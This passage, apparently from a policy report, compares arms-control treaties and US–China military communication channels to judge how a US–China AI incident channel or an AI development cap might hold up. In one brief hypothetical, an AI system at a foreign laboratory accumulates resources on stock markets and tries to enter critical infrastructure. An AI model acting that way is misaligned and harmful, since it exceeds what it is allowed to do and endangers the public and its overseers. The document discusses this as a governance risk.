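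In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but without a right to inspect it could not disprove the story, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Meselson later visited the city with colleagues, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

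The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light mainly because people disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites. The visits stopped within a few years, before the experts had seen the main military laboratories. Since 2021 the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

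The Soviet Union adds more than 16 years of unbroken membership in the Biological Weapons Convention to a count of party-years, although it ran a secret weapons programme. Leaving would have exposed the programme, so a government that planned to cheat had a strong reason to stay. Length of membership is very weak evidence of compliance when nobody can inspect. The United States also stayed, although it suspected Soviet cheating. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so leaving would have freed it to build weapons it didn't want. An alleged Russian violation helped end the INF Treaty, but the United States wanted some of the missiles that treaty banned.

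The Sverdlovsk accident also resembles the accidents that an AI incident channel would cover. The Soviet government knew what had happened and lied about it for over a decade, because a truthful report would have exposed a secret programme. The US or Chinese government could have the same motive to conceal an accident involving a secret military AI system.

### Treaties that the major powers left or never joined

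Major powers have left two multilateral security treaties in Europe. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped tanks, artillery and aircraft for NATO members and the former Warsaw Pact states. Russia stopped applying it in December 2007 and formally left in November 2023. The United States and its allies then suspended their participation, but the treaty has not been terminated.

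The Open Skies Treaty, which China never joined, allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021 and gave the American exit as its reason, which shows that two rivals do not decide independently whether to stay. The treaty remains in force for the other members, but it no longer allows flights over the United States or Russia, the two countries that most needed reassurance about each other.

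The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China both signed that September, but neither has ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. Helfer (2012) cites the view that a treaty requiring ratification by named states would presumably end if one of them later withdrew. If so, the test ban would be about as fragile as a two-party agreement, despite its 187 signatories.

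The United States, Russia and China also never joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. About 165 states had joined the mine ban, which took effect in 1999, and none left for a quarter of a century. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how Russia's neighbours saw their defence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although other parties dispute whether the text allows this. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, the first state to do so.

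Before these exits, the mine ban had gone more than 3,000 party-years without a departure. Then five countries that border Russia left within two months, all because of the threat from Russia. A forecast based on the average for all members would have put the risk of exit near zero. That would have been far too low for these five, because most members faced no comparable threat.

### The tally for the United States and China

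The unit here is the joint year, in which the United States and China were both parties to a convention. In the order of the table above, the five weapons conventions contribute

$$42.9+34.7+42.1+31.2+29.6 = 180.5$$

joint years up to 4 December 2026, and neither country has left in that time. If these conventions had failed as often as the arms limits between Washington and Moscow, we would expect five or six departures here.

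| Group | Treaties | Both joined | Both still parties on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space, Non-Proliferation, Biological, Chemical, Certain Conventional Weapons | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test ban, mine ban, cluster munitions ban | 3 | 0 | – |
| CFE and Open Skies | 2 | 0 | – |
| World Health Organization, Paris Agreement, UNESCO, UN climate convention | 4 | 4 | 2, with US exits announced from both |

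The rows should not be added together. The treaties in the last row were included because the United States left them or said it would, so they can't show how often it leaves. The first eight conventions are also a selection, so joining five of them doesn't mean that the two countries join about 60% of weapons conventions. The list does show that they could join the conventions they found acceptable and stay out of the others, so their record as members overstates their willingness to accept limits.

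The 180 joint years all fall within the same 43 calendar years, and US–China relations in that period were never as bad as US–Soviet relations at their worst. The five conventions also mostly restrict weapons that neither government was eager to have. The last row of the table shows that the United States will leave institutions it shares with China when an administration sees little benefit in them. So far it has stayed in the weapons conventions while leaving agreements on health and climate. But it left the INF Treaty in 2019 and Open Skies in 2020, so that restraint doesn't extend to security treaties in general.

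## What happened when the United States and China built similar channels?

Between 1998 and 2015 the United States and China set up six channels for handling dangerous military or digital conduct. Neither government has formally withdrawn from any of them. But China has repeatedly cancelled meetings or refused calls over other disputes, usually about Taiwan, and the channel on hacking stopped meeting without announcement. The six have formally lasted about as well as the narrow US–Soviet agreements, but they have been much less reliable in use.

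### Six channels on a fixed list

| Channel | Began | Legal form | Meetings due and held | Known interruptions | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 19 January 1998 | Agreement between defence ministries | One annual meeting; held in 6 of the first 10 calendar years, and in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | December 2020, over the agenda; August 2022 to April 2024, over Taiwan | In force and meeting |
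| Leaders' hotline | May 1998 | Agreement between governments | None due | None | No notice of ending; recent use unknown |
| Defense Telephone Link | 29 February 2008 | Agreement between governments | Calls on request | Call refused in February 2023, after the balloon shootdown | No notice of ending |
| Memorandum on notifying major military activities | November 2014 | Voluntary memorandum between ministries | Yearly assessment at the defence policy talks | August 2022 to January 2024, over Taiwan | No notice of ending |
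| Memorandum on air and sea encounters | November 2014 | Memorandum between ministries | Yearly review at the maritime talks | August 2022 to April 2024, over Taiwan | In use; reviewed in November 2026 |
| Cyber commitment, with dialogue and hotline | 25 September 2015 | Parallel statements by the two governments | Two sessions a year; three held by December 2016, then one under a new name | None announced | Dialogue lapsed after October 2017 |

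As with the Soviet agreements, "none" means that no refusal is publicly known. The *Table of International Treaties* lists the maritime agreement in the State Department's printed series of treaties and other international acts, and the catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of State's *Telecommunication* (2012) places the telephone agreement in the same series. These are the two most formal texts on the list, and China suspended one of them for 20 months.

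### A maritime agreement without rules

The United States meant its 1998 maritime agreement with China to repeat its Incidents at Sea agreement with the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American negotiators left the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. They kept the yearly meetings in alternating countries and the confidentiality, but the text omits most of what made the Soviet agreement useful to captains.

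The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998) commits the two ministries only to consult, on an agenda that both must accept. Avoiding accidents at sea is one of the topics they may discuss, but the agreement sets no rules of conduct. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a study for the US Congress, describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking".

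Unlike the US–Soviet agreement, the 1998 US–China agreement doesn't require the two sides to give advance notice of dangerous exercises or to report incidents. Its only regular product is a signed summary of the annual meeting.

In a crisis, the two sides can hold a special meeting under the agreement if both consent. A ministry that cannot attend a meeting need only say so in writing, and either side can end the agreement on three months' notice. Progress was slow even when the meetings took place. The two navies held their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill, in 2006, after eight years of talks.

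The two countries adopted most of the missing rules in 2014 and 2015. In April 2014 China's navy joined others in the western Pacific in adopting a common code of signals for ships that meet unexpectedly. It had blocked the code in 2012. The November 2014 memorandum added rules for encounters between ships, including the 1972 agreement's ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radars. A September 2015 annex extended the rules to aircraft.

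Behaviour did not improve as the rules would suggest. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. The Pentagon published the figure to put pressure on China, and the count would also rise if the Americans flew more patrols. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two militaries' main problem was a lack of agreed rules.

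The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the agreements' rank explains part of the difference. Incidents at Sea was an agreement between two governments, whereas the maritime agreement binds only two ministries. China's leaders have told their defence ministry several times to break off contact, and a higher-ranking agreement might be more awkward to suspend. But the cyber commitment came from the two presidents, and it faded sooner than the maritime agreement.

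### Unanswered calls, from 2001 to the balloon

In December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." Within six months, the two countries had the maritime agreement and a hotline between their presidents. The Federation of American Scientists traces the hotline to an agreement of April 1998.

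Prueher was ambassador in Beijing on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Prueher now had the phone numbers, but in the first hours neither the foreign ministry nor the military would answer or return his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and the aircraft until July.

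On 14 and 15 September 2001, more than five months after the collision, the two militaries held a special meeting in Guam under the maritime agreement to discuss how to avoid another. This was a reasonable use of the agreement as written, but the agreement did nothing to manage the crisis. The United States was also partly responsible for the break in contacts. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted military exchanges after the collision and approved them case by case, and the two sides did not resume senior defence talks until December 2002.

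The United States then formally proposed a telephone line between the two defence ministries in February 2004, but China gave no positive signal until June 2007. George W. Bush raised it directly with President Hu Jintao that September, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. The two governments signed an agreement in February 2008, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call on 9 April, congratulating his counterpart on a promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

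The first operational call, in May 2008, was about American aircraft bringing relief supplies after the Sichuan earthquake. When Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, Gates did not use the line. According to Kan, China's military did not agree to use it in practice until May 2011. American officials then began using it for routine conversations, perhaps because calls are easier to ignore if they only ever bring alarming news.

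In September 2015 the two ministries set out a voluntary procedure for crisis calls. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), a caller normally gives 48 hours' notice but may skip it in a crisis. The other side should answer the request in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". If the requested official is unavailable, someone else may take the call.

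The line's hardest test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. This defeated the purpose of the line, but China could do it without breaking any promise because the 2015 text allows a prompt refusal.

China did take American calls in at least one case. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by phone with his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and again in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Milley later told Congress that intelligence suggested the Chinese feared an American attack, and that he had called to reassure them. China had an obvious interest in hearing from Milley, whereas in 2001 and 2023 its leaders may have preferred to settle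 their own position, or to show their anger, before talking.

### Cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024

After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks on 5 August: those between theatre commanders, the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. It also suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including drugs and climate change. None of these talks or subjects had caused the dispute. Each of the two 2014 memoranda relied on one of the cancelled meetings for its yearly review, so the decision interrupted three of the six channels.

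The maritime talks had already failed once, in December 2020, when the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video meeting. The American command called this a failure to honour the agreement. China's navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda and shorten the annual meeting. Because the agreement requires both sides to accept the agenda, each could claim the other had broken it. The two sides met again in December 2021, for the last time before the cancellation.

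At the November 2023 summit that set up the AI talks, Biden and Xi also agreed to restore military contacts. The two countries' most senior officers spoke by video that December. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 after a 17-month break, and the maritime talks resumed in April after a 20-month break. The theatre commanders were the last to speak, in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command. The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk* reports that Paparo urged China to reconsider its "dangerous, coercive" tactics in the South China Sea.

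After the summit, many of the talks resumed and American officials reported fewer risky intercepts. The renewed talks may have made Chinese pilots more careful, or Xi may have ordered both the talks and the restraint.

The maritime talks have been held twice a year without a break since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, relaying a South China Morning Post report. The latest session ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, overlapping with the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. The two sides reviewed the rules on encounters and chose topics for 2027, and their working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

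The recent maritime talks have continued despite some friction. The November 2025 meeting in Hawaii followed months of trade tension, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. China condemned a $330 million American arms sale to Taiwan that same week, according to TAG24's *US and China hold "frank and constructive" talks on maritime security*, but still sent its delegation. A month later Washington approved a Taiwan package worth more than $10 billion, and the next working group met on schedule in May 2026. China suspended military contacts over arms sales in 2008 and 2010, so Beijing may now value the talks more. It may also be protecting a period of good relations between the two presidents, in which case the talks would be at risk if those relations worsened.

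### One round of nuclear talks

The two governments have talked much less about nuclear weapons. Hu Jintao and George W. Bush discussed starting a nuclear dialogue in April 2006, but more than a year later an American defence official complained that China's military had still not followed up. Officials finally held talks on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023.

Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, saw that meeting and a January 2024 meeting that included military officials as evidence that China had relaxed its stance on bilateral arms talks. Three months after they published, China suspended the arms control talks. On 17 July 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere for the talks. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing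 to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

No second round is publicly known. These talks are not on the fixed list because they had no founding agreement or schedule. They do show that China will link even talks on nuclear risk to Taiwan, and that one good meeting is weak evidence for a forecast. Specialists who followed China's nuclear policy closely saw an opening shortly before it closed.

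### Why China suspends talks, and how the Americans reply

Chinese officials mostly explain the suspensions by saying that useful talks need a suitable political atmosphere. After the balloon shootdown, defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said China had refused Austin's call because the American action had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Kan reports that Chen Zhou, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, explained the reasoning in a 2011 interview with the military's newspaper. Chen said Western militaries treat openness as the way to build trust, whereas China's military considers trust a condition for openness.

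On that view, a channel is a sign of good relations, and keeping it open after a serious insult would send the wrong message. So the channel will probably close just when the Americans most want to use it.

The second Chinese objection is that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate close to China. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' surrounding waters and airspace. After the May 2026 working group, China's navy agreed that communication helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, but opposed "close-in reconnaissance" and the use of freedom of navigation as a pretext for undermining China's security, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety*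 (2026).

A legal dispute lies behind this. International law gives a coastal state rights over fish, oil and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China says it may also restrict foreign military activity there, and the United States says it may not. If the American patrols are illegitimate, an agreement on how to conduct them safely looks like permission. At the October 2010 maritime meeting, the Chinese side even rejected the possibility of an accident, saying that any new collision would be the Americans' fault.

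China's conduct weakens the legal argument. Its navy operated in the American 200-mile zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2012, and it sent intelligence ships to both in 2014. The strategic argument does not depend on the law. The United States flies far more patrols near China than China flies near American coasts, so it gains more from making those patrols safe. By the 1970s the Soviet navy was following American fleets across the world's oceans, so it had more to gain from shared rules than China does.

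American officials reply that talks matter most when relations are bad. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in January 2011 that military contacts should be neither a reward nor a punishment. Austin told the 2023 Singapore conference that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity." The Americans have conceded nothing on the patrols. Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation when the maritime talks resumed in 2024, called the talks his command's main way of discussing safety directly with China's military, but added that American forces would keep operating wherever international law allows (VOV World).

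Washington has not always followed its own principle. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 and restricted them after the 2001 collision. Some Americans also doubt that better communication would help. Randy Schriver, a former State Department official, argued in 2009 that the maritime agreement already provided a way to handle incidents, and that China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about using the agreement. Paparo said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, the dangerous encounters were Chinese policy, and a channel designed to correct misunderstandings could do little about them.

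The disagreement may be narrowing. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, and the two militaries have promised to conclude a memorandum on the subject. Neither step shows what China would do with such a mechanism after another visit like Pelosi's.

### The promise on commercial hacking

The cyber commitment is the closest the two countries have come to a promise about conduct on computer networks. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Each government published the commitment in its list of results from the visit. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so the theft of US government personnel records on more than 21 million people, disclosed that summer, would not have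 broken it.

They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and to set up a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. Ministers met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and the hotline opened in 2016. Little is publicly known about its use.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years, but much of the fall came before the promise. It began in mid-2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and overlapped with Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which may have curbed officers who were stealing secrets for private profit. The drop was steepest in the summer before the September 2015 visit, which suggests that the threat of sanctions and the approaching summit also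 mattered.

FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected and traced to China, so the figure would have fallen if hackers had become more careful, even if they stole just as much. The fall was probably real, given its size, but nobody can say how much of it the commitment caused. The hacking also continued. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the announcement, the first a day after it.

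The dialogue faded when the US administration changed. In 2017 Donald Trump and Xi replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, that October. A trade war began in 2018. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the bounds of the 2015 agreement, and in December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into 2018. China denied the accusations. Neither government announced that it was leaving the agreement, so the commitment may still formally be in effect.

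The promise seems to have roughly held for about two years. The other channels all lasted longer before their first serious failure, except the maritime agreement, whose second annual meeting did not take place on schedule. The promise was also the only one of the six that required either government to give up something valuable in peacetime, since the others call for meetings, notices, calls and careful navigation.

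### The tally

In the order of the table, and counting the cyber commitment as still standing, the six channels contribute

$$28.9+28.6+18.8+12.1+12.1+11.2 = 111.7$$

agreement-years.

| Outcome | US–China channels | Narrow US–Soviet agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or signed | 6 | 9 |
| Brought into operation | 6 | 8 |
| Agreement-years in force | 112 | 378 |
| Ended by withdrawal or expiry | 0 | 0 |
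| Lapsed without notice | 1 | None known |
| Interrupted | 4 | At least 1 |
| Never operated | 0 | 1 |

The lapsed channel is the cyber commitment, which does not count as ended because nobody withdrew and it had no expiry date. But by October 2019 the cyber dialogue would have failed the two-year test set for the AI incident channel. Counting the commitment as ended in October 2017 would give one ending in about 103 agreement-years.

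The four interrupted channels were the maritime agreement, the telephone link and the two memoranda. These interruptions were far from independent, since one Chinese announcement caused three of them and the balloon incident followed six months later. Counting political breaks is more informative. Military or nuclear talks stopped or shrank in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024. That is six breaks in almost 29 years, or about one every five years. Five were Chinese decisions and one was largely American. Military contacts resumed after each of the first five breaks.

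The channels have survived more often than they have met regularly. In the maritime agreement's first ten calendar years, the two sides never held the annual meeting three years in a row. They missed 1999, 2001, 2004 and 2007, according to Kan's record. They have now held it three years in a row, from 2024 to 2026, during a period when both presidents wanted the talks to continue.

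## Which precedent does an AI arrangement resemble?

The AI incident channel most closely resembles existing US–China channels, especially the 2015 cyber commitment. Its purpose is much the same as that of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, but its legal basis is weaker and it depends on reports from private companies. A cap on AI development would be more like the US–Soviet arms limits, and harder to check than most of them. The best precedent for a rule on military AI depends on whether the other side could see a violation. The number of parties matters less, because most known reasons why agreements last apply to two states as well as to 150.

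### Rules that both sides want to keep

Two governments that don't trust each other can still keep an agreement if breaking it would hurt whichever one broke it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of a driver who announces that he will keep to the right and suggests that others do the same, since otherwise they will crash. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement worked partly in this way, because a collision damaged both ships. The multilateral collision regulations work in the same way for merchant ships of many countries, so this explanation favours neither bilateral nor multilateral agreements.

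Countries that share an interest can still disagree about the terms, though. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a trade-off between shared benefits and each side's wish to get the best deal for itself. The United States and China both want to avoid collisions, but China would prefer to avoid them by having the American patrols leave.

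Agreements are also easier to keep when they require little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most of their treaties largely because they sign ones that barely change what they would have done anyway. They called the size of the required change the depth of an agreement. A deeper agreement can bring larger gains, but it also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

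Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, similarly argues that the United States may accept a treaty of unlimited duration because the treaty is too vague to commit it to much. She contrasts the convention against racial discrimination, which remains in force, with the coffee agreements that began in 1962. The United States helped enforce those agreements' export quotas, which kept coffee prices up, against its usual free-market principles. The coffee agreements are gone, but they arguably required more of the United States than the convention does.

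Depth fits the historical record better than any other single explanation. It explains why the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War and the limits on nuclear tests, which required little, lasted so long, and why the ABM and INF treaties ended once the United States wanted the weapons they banned. If anything, depth favours having few parties. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that a government seeking a deep agreement may limit it to a smaller group of countries with similar preferences. The United States and China are a small enough group, but their preferences are not similar.

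### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their weapons mainly because inspections would reveal other military information to the other side. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, since a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

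Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In the simplest version there are no inspectors, so the watching state relies on satellites and spies. Slightly simplified in notation, a deal can hold if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k.$$

The left side is the cheater's expected loss. $S$ is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater's secret programme succeeds with probability $\lambda$, which reveals the cheating. If it has not yet succeeded, intelligence detects it with probability $\tau$. In either case the cheater loses the reward. The right side is the cheater's expected gain, which is the advantage $G$ of having the new weapon times the chance of getting it, minus the cost $k$ of trying. The factor $\delta$,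 just below one, discounts the future.

As an invented example, let $S$ be 20, $G$ 50, $k$ 1 and $\delta$ 0.99. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as intelligence would catch it at least 11% of the time. If the chance of success is instead 20%, with all else equal, intelligence has to catch it at least 31% of the time. A deal therefore needs much better monitoring when secret work can succeed quickly, which is a bad sign for AI deals if a breakthrough could come suddenly.

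Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they can leave the inspected state weaker in a later conflict. When that damage is large, no level of access will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after the Gulf War and in Britain's resistance to inspections between the world wars. The most successful limits of the interwar period covered large warships, which spies could count. Most of the Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

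*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to 24 military technologies. Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Ships are widely used, but a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, including drones, cyber weapons and space weapons, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where arms control has almost always failed.

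AI software also seems to fall in the dead zone. The same model can help a shipping company or plan an attack, and businesses and armed forces both use AI for many purposes. But the dead zone is a problem for agreements that limit weapons, so it counts against a cap and has little bearing on a channel that involves no inspections.

The theory gives no reason to prefer bilateral agreements to multilateral ones, or the reverse. A neutral inspectorate might ease the problem if it could report whether a state had complied without revealing anything else it saw. That may be one reason China prefers multilateral to bilateral verification, a preference noted in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024).

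### Exit, renewal and legal form

An exit clause insures governments against a deal that turns out badly, which Helfer explains makes them more willing to sign and to accept deeper commitments. But if leaving is too easy, each side has less reason to invest in an agreement that the other may soon abandon. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements did not. A multilateral convention survives the loss of a member, so having many parties helps if the aim is to preserve the treaty itself, but it does nothing to keep the United States or China in.

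Some treaties also let a party suspend its obligations for a time without leaving. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade invoked one such clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the agreement survived until the World Trade Organization replaced it. China's suspensions of military talks had a similar effect, but no clause limited how long they lasted. An AI agreement that allowed a pause of, say, 60 days might bring Beijing back sooner after a dispute over Taiwan. But the channel could then be closed in the weeks when the two governments most needed it.

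A fixed term can make sense when nobody knows how a subject will develop. Koremenos studied 234 randomly chosen agreements and found that governments tend to set an end date when they are highly uncertain about the consequences of cooperating. The coffee exporters couldn't have agreed on permanent quotas, because African producers were growing quickly and Brazil wanted to protect its share, but they could accept quotas for a few years. Later agreements cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8%. AI is at least as hard to predict as coffee, so a cap on computing power would probably need regular revision. Two governments can usually renegotiate more easily than 150, which favours a small number of parties. But a fixed term can run out with nothing to follow it, as New START's did. The automatic three-year renewals of the Incidents at Sea agreement avoid that risk and still give each side a regular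 chance to leave.

The evidence on legal form is weaker than it first appears. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares the duration of all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported in the US government's *Treaties in Force* series from 1982 to 2012. Agreements that went through the Senate lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other influences. He attributes the difference to the political effort of winning two-thirds of the Senate, which shows the other country that the president is serious.

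Koremenos objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements delivered food aid for a few years and then expired as planned, but Nyarko's method counts these as failures. The United States made four such agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, a sign of steady cooperation. Among the 76 American agreements in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. Some or all of the gap Nyarko found could therefore reflect what the agreements were for.

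In the nuclear record, Senate approval did not make agreements last. The ABM, INF, START I and New START treaties all won approval and have all ended, while the eight working narrow agreements, none of which went to the Senate, are still in force. What an agreement restricts seems to matter much more than its legal form, and legal form gives no reason to prefer few parties or many.

### Proposals that follow two-party precedents

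Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures agreement. Each government would warn the other about serious AI accidents, over existing hotlines or a new one. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the drone's behaviour was unintended. The agreement could also require notice of major training runs or new military AI systems, as the 1971 agreement does for some missile launches. Ruhl thinks such a deal is politically feasible because it need not cover sensitive matters such as American chip export controls.

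Ruhl's proposal for training runs drew on a 2023 executive order that required companies to notify the US government of their training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the proposal would now need another source of information. The accident warnings are easier to arrange, and the channel announced in September 2026 is close to what Ruhl had in mind.

CNAS has looked more to the 1972 naval agreement. Its 2021 paper suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave when they meet another country's forces. Countries could see whether such rules were being followed by watching how close a drone flies, even though they cannot inspect the software that controls it. The paper also describes how such rules can fail. A rule is unlikely to survive a war if it takes away a new weapon's main advantage, as the rules on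 attacking merchant ships did for submarines. Those rules were long-standing by the First World War, but submarines could obey them only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

CNAS's 2024 study is more cautious and more detailed. Under its plan, the United States would first declare its own rules for uncrewed craft, then use the existing maritime talks to negotiate small additions to its agreements with China. A fuller agreement could later set radio frequencies for contact with crewed ships, forbid the two sides from blinding each other's navigation sensors, and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except the nuclear weapons ban. According to the study, the rules would probably be of limited use in a full-blown crisis, when one or both sides might set them aside.

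Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the 1998 US–China maritime agreement. The dialogue they propose would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Existing defence channels would continue to handle military AI in the physical world. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

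The 1998 maritime agreement is mixed evidence for that claim, because the two sides often missed or suspended the talks but resumed them after every break. A dialogue with the four functions that Godek and Elmgren list would give officials more to do than that agreement did, which might give both sides more reason to keep meeting.

These proposals are linked. Ruhl discloses that the fund he manages paid for the 2024 CNAS study. Ruhl and the 2021 paper both cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who has recommended learning from the 1972 agreement, as a sign of Chinese interest. One officer's writing shows that the idea can be discussed in China, but not that the leadership wants it.

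### Arguments for bringing in other states

Many states and companies may soon be able to build dangerous AI systems, and a two-party agreement leaves most of them out. Ruhl imagines a leading laboratory in a third country whose system starts to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure. This possibility matters little for an incident channel, since China could still use it to warn the United States about someone else's system, but it is a serious objection to a two-party cap. The ABM, INF and New START cases all involved a country outside the treaty, and any AI laboratory outside a cap could keep building while American and Chinese companies held back. A cap on the two countries would at first cover most of the leading developers, but it is hard to say for how long.

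Supporters of a broad convention can also argue that leaving one harms a country more than leaving a bilateral agreement, because it offends every remaining member. Schmidt's data support this, but the effect he found was modest, and the United States still left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement.

China prefers to work through the United Nations. Beijing also tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, according to CNAS. An agreement in the form China prefers might last longer because Beijing would be less suspicious of it. But China accepted a bilateral channel in September 2026, and a multilateral convention would also need support from Washington, which opposes global governance of AI.

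A smaller multilateral step could still help. In 2014, Pacific navies adopted a code of signals through a regional forum, and the United States and China then drew on it for their own rules on encounters. CNAS recommends repeating that sequence for uncrewed craft. Governments could do the same with a definition of an AI incident, which the two countries might accept more readily from a technical body than from each other.

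### Why software is harder to govern than ships

The naval precedent may not suit AI at all, and a nuclear one may not either. In 1972 each navy could see the other's ships, tell whose they were, and send a complaint to the government that commanded them. Drones and uncrewed ships partly meet these conditions, but AI agents working over the internet mostly don't.

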